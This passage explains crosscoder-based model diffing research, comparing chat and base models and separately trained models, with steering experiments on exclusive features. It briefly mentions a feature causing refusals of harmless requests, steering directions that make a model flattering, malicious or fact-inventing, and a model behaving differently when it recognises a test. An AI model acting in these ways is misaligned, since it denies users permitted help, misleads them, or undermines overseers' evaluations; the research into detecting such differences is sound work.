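An entry can be specific to the chat model and still have no effect on its answers. Minder and colleagues therefore took the base model's activations, added the contributions of selected entries, Σⱼ fⱼvⱼ, and passed the result through the chat model's remaining layers. They used the KL divergence to measure how far the output was from the chat model's own. This resembles stitching, but the entries replace the trained stitching layer.

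Using the whole dictionary reduced the divergence by 59% over full responses and by 78% over nine tokens near the start, where the two models differ most. The two types of crosscoder did about equally well. But when Minder and colleagues ranked the 3,176 BatchTopK entries by Δ, the top half reduced the early divergence by 50% and the bottom half by only 6%. In the standard crosscoder, entries with a high Δ worked no better than those with a low Δ, but ranking the same entries by latent scaling did identify the influential ones.

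The dictionary misses much of the difference between the two models. Over full responses, the part of the chat model's activations that the crosscoder failed to reconstruct reduced the divergence slightly more than the reconstructed part did. A crosscoder can therefore find real differences between two models without finding all of them.

Many of the BatchTopK entries had recognizable meanings. One responded to false statements by the user, another to questions about the model's own experiences, and several to different grounds for refusing a request. About 40% of the chat-only entries were active mainly on template tokens, the markers that separate the user's messages from the model's. Replacing the base run's activations with the chat model's at those tokens alone worked at least as well as adding the more chat-specific half of the entries.

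The choice of text can therefore affect which differences a crosscoder finds. The open-source replication used plain speaker labels instead of Gemma's official template, which often breaks the base model. The replication's developers suspected that some chat-specific features respond mainly to the official markers, and the 40% figure suggests that a dataset without those markers could miss many of these features.

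A chat-specific entry also isn't necessarily a concept that the model learned during fine-tuning. Minder and colleagues can't distinguish new concepts from old ones that have become active in new situations. *Stage-Wise Model Diffing*, by Bricken, Mishra-Sharma and colleagues, instead starts with a sparse autoencoder trained on the original model and fine-tunes its dictionary to track how each existing entry changes. *Crosscoding Through Time* (2025) applies a shared dictionary to checkpoints from pretraining to find out when concepts appear and whether they persist.

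### Comparing models trained separately

A crosscoder can also compare models of different widths, because each model has its own encoder and decoder weights. Lindsey and colleagues trained one crosscoder on ten layers from each of three models of increasing size, then grouped the layers by the features they shared. The early layers of all three models formed one group and the late layers another. The middle layers of the smallest model were separate from those of the two larger models, which may mean that larger models develop new kinds of features in their middle layers.

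For separately trained models, BatchTopK's preference for shared entries can become a drawback. An exclusive entry takes up a place in the code but improves the reconstruction of only one model, so it has to compete with entries that improve both. Jiralerspong and Bricken (2026), in *Cross-Architecture Model Diffing with Crosscoders*, address this with a dedicated-feature crosscoder. It divides the dictionary into three parts before training:

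- Entries for the first model read only its activations and reconstruct only that model.
- Entries for the second model do the same for the second.
- Shared entries read and reconstruct both.

In the main experiments, each exclusive part contained 5% of the dictionary's 131,072 entries. Because the researcher chooses the number of exclusive entries in advance, that number doesn't measure how different the models are. Training may also fill the exclusive parts with concepts that both models have.

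Jiralerspong and Bricken measured this risk on synthetic data with 2,048 known concepts, each a random direction in a 256-dimensional space. Each model had 51 of these concepts that the other lacked. They applied a random affine map to the second model's concepts to imitate the unrelated axes of separately trained networks. They counted a concept as recovered if the direction of some dictionary entry had a cosine similarity above 0.8 with it.

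The dedicated-feature crosscoder recovered more of the exclusive concepts than a standard crosscoder, especially when the dictionary had fewer entries than there were concepts. It usually also produced more false positives, some of which were shared concepts placed in an exclusive part of the dictionary, while others matched no concept. All the crosscoders learned exclusive concepts later than shared ones, but the delay was shorter with dedicated entries. Jiralerspong and Bricken accept the extra false positives because they want to screen new models for dangerous behaviour, where missing a difference is worse than checking a false positive.

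They then compared two pairs of language models, using 100 million matched tokens from web pages and conversations for each pair. The models in a pair divide text differently, so "1989" may be one token in one model and "198" followed by "9" in the other. When this happened, they extended the shorter piece until both pieces covered the same text, then used each model's activation at the last token. This method aligned more than 99% of the sampled texts.

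### Checking exclusive features by steering

To find out what an entry does, Jiralerspong and Bricken added its direction to the model's activations at every token while the model wrote an answer:

h′ = h + αsvⱼ,

where s is the entry's highest activation in the training data and α sets the strength. A negative α subtracts the direction.

| Models compared | Feature and model | Effect of steering |
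|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and Qwen3-8B | Alignment with the Chinese Communist Party, in Qwen | Adding it produced propaganda about Tiananmen Square; subtracting it produced a more truthful answer |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and Qwen3-8B | American exceptionalism, in Llama | Adding it produced claims of American superiority |
| GPT-OSS-20B and DeepSeek-R1-0528-Qwen3-8B | Refusal on copyright grounds, in GPT-OSS | Adding it led to refusals of harmless requests, such as a sandwich recipe; subtracting it stopped refusals |
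| GPT-OSS-20B and DeepSeek-R1-0528-Qwen3-8B | Identity as ChatGPT, in GPT-OSS | Adding it made the model claim to be ChatGPT |
| GPT-OSS-20B and DeepSeek-R1-0528-Qwen3-8B | Alignment with the Chinese Communist Party, in DeepSeek | Similar to the effect in Qwen |

The copyright feature is the best evidence that the method can reveal unexpected differences, because earlier work had already suggested looking for political ones. Subtracting the copyright feature removed the refusals, but the model then usually invented the text instead of reproducing it correctly. The last row is a weaker replication than it may seem, because that DeepSeek model is built on a Qwen3 model.

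These effects show that the features influence the models that have them. It is harder to show that the other model lacks them. Jiralerspong and Bricken trained an affine map between the two models, as Chen and colleagues had done for stitching, and used it to translate each feature's direction. They then steered both models and asked Claude Opus 4.1 to rate the similarity of the effects from 1 to 5. The exclusivity score is 6 minus this rating. Entries from the dedicated parts scored 5 more often than the most one-sided entries of a standard crosscoder, many of which scored 1. Each of the five features in the table either scored 5 or came from a comparison in which the highlighted features scored 5.

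A score of 5 can also mean that the map failed. One Llama feature with this score concerns floating islands. Steering with it made Llama describe itself as a floating island resort, while the translated direction made Qwen repeat phrases about "the user". Yet Qwen can probably represent floating islands. Jiralerspong and Bricken claim only that Qwen has no direct linear counterpart to Llama's direction, but even this claim depends on the quality of the map.

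The published formula may make the translation worse. It multiplies the direction by the map's matrix and then adds the map's constant term. A direction is a difference between two activations, so the constant should cancel. Adding it would shift every translated direction by the same vector. In three of the five published examples, Qwen's steered answers drifted into repetitive text about the user. This fits the explanation, but strong steering alone may also make Qwen repeat itself.

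The features also varied between runs. Jiralerspong and Bricken trained dedicated-feature crosscoders with different seeds and exclusive parts of different sizes. The broad feature for alignment with the Chinese Communist Party appeared in all five runs, and the one for American exceptionalism appeared in four. Several narrower features, such as one for the status of Taiwan, each appeared in only two or three. A feature's absence from one run is therefore weak evidence that the models don't differ in that respect.

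Most of the exclusive entries did not correspond to meaningful differences in behaviour. Jiralerspong and Bricken also had trouble using the method to compare base models with their fine-tuned versions. They recommend using it to produce candidates, which researchers then have to check by other means.

There is some evidence that developers compare models this way before release. According to Jiralerspong and Bricken, Anthropic used model diffing for the 2025 system card of Claude Sonnet 4.5 to track how the model came to behave differently when it recognized a test. Anthropic may not have used a crosscoder, since "model diffing" covers several methods.

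### A mixture-of-experts model and a dense model

The three clear groups in Claude 3 Sonnet may be typical only of closely related models. In *Sparse Crosscoders for diffing MoEs and Dense models*, Chaudhari, Hundia and Gulati (2026) trained two five-layer language models from scratch on the same billion tokens of code, scientific papers and stories. One was an ordinary dense model, and the other was a mixture of experts, which replaces each feed-forward layer with several smaller networks and sends each token to only a few of them. Both used the same number of parameters per token.

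A standard crosscoder labelled many entries as shared although their directions in the two models had a cosine similarity near zero. Chaudhari and colleagues conclude that the crosscoder overestimates how much the models share. But the similarities would also be near zero if the models shared every feature and their axes were unrelated. Some entries had almost exactly opposite directions, which is harder to explain because directions in a wide layer are rarely opposite by chance.

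Chaudhari and colleagues then reserved some entries for shared features, gave each of them the same direction in both models, and penalized them less than the others. Earlier work on fine-tuned models had set the penalty on shared entries to 0.1 to 0.2 times the ordinary one. Here that setting led to poor reconstructions, and they needed a ratio of about 0.7. They attribute the change to separately trained models differing more from each other. Requiring identical directions may also contribute, since it makes sense only if the models' axes correspond. Jiralerspong and Bricken's design avoids this problem by giving each shared entry a separate direction in each model.

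The best version also used BatchTopK and explained about 87% of the variance in the activations. It gave these counts, with Δ running from the mixture of experts at 0 to the dense model at 1:

| Label | Range of Δ | Entries | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mixture of experts only | 0 to 0.3 | 910 | 4% |
| Shared | 0.3 to 0.7 | 18,940 | 82% |
| Dense only | 0.7 to 1 | 3,226 | 14% |

The values of Δ did not form three distinct groups, so the counts depend heavily on the thresholds. An entry falls into one of the exclusive ranges here even if its shorter direction is 60% as long as the other, whereas Minder and colleagues' thresholds allow at most 20%.

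Chaudhari and colleagues infer that the mixture of experts has fewer but more specialized features. Its exclusive entries were active more often than the shared ones, which doesn't obviously fit that description, and nobody has yet examined what the exclusive entries mean. The difference in counts could also come partly from the scale of the activations. If the dense model's activations were twice as large, an equally shared entry would have a Δ of 0.75 and count as dense-only. Chaudhari and colleagues do not mention rescaling the activations. They also do not compare two dense models trained from different seeds, which would show how many exclusive entries to expect without any difference in architecture.

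### What a shared entry shows

An entry counts as shared if its activation on certain inputs helps to reconstruct both models. Because the encoder reads both models at once, a shared entry may still represent a distinction that only one of them makes. Suppose we train a crosscoder on networks A and C. The entry for x₁ has the direction (1, 0) in A and 1 in C, and the entry for x₂ has (0, 1) in A and 1 in C. Both reconstructions are perfect, every direction has length 1, and Δ is 0.5 for both entries. The norm test therefore labels x₁ and x₂ as shared, although C stores only their sum and the encoder has to use A to distinguish them.

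Universal sparse autoencoders (Thasarathan et al., 2025) also learn one dictionary for several models. They compute the code from one model's activations at a time and use it to reconstruct the activations of all the models. This would expose the problem with C, because a code computed from C alone contains only x₁ + x₂ and can't reconstruct A's two units. A researcher could run the same check on a crosscoder by training a separate encoder for each model and testing whether each encoder can predict the shared entry's activation.

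Both models may contain a feature but use it differently. B's direction for x₁ is (1, 1), and half of its squared length comes from the unit that B's output layer doesn't use. The crosscoder's loss doesn't include the output, so it counts reconstruction errors in that unit as much as errors in any other. To show that a shared entry has the same role in both models, a researcher has to intervene along uⱼ in the first and vⱼ in the second and compare the effects.

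Jiralerspong and Bricken did something close to this with directions that make Llama flattering, malicious or prone to inventing facts. They had found these directions without the crosscoder, and none had a cosine similarity above 0.38 with any single entry. To translate a direction, they took the ten shared entries with the most similar directions in Llama and averaged those entries' directions in Qwen, giving more weight to the closer matches. The translated direction for flattery made Qwen behave much as Llama had. The shared dictionary therefore captures some correspondence between the effects of the two models' directions, as well as between when they are active. But the test used ten entries together, so it doesn't show that each of them has the same effect in both models.
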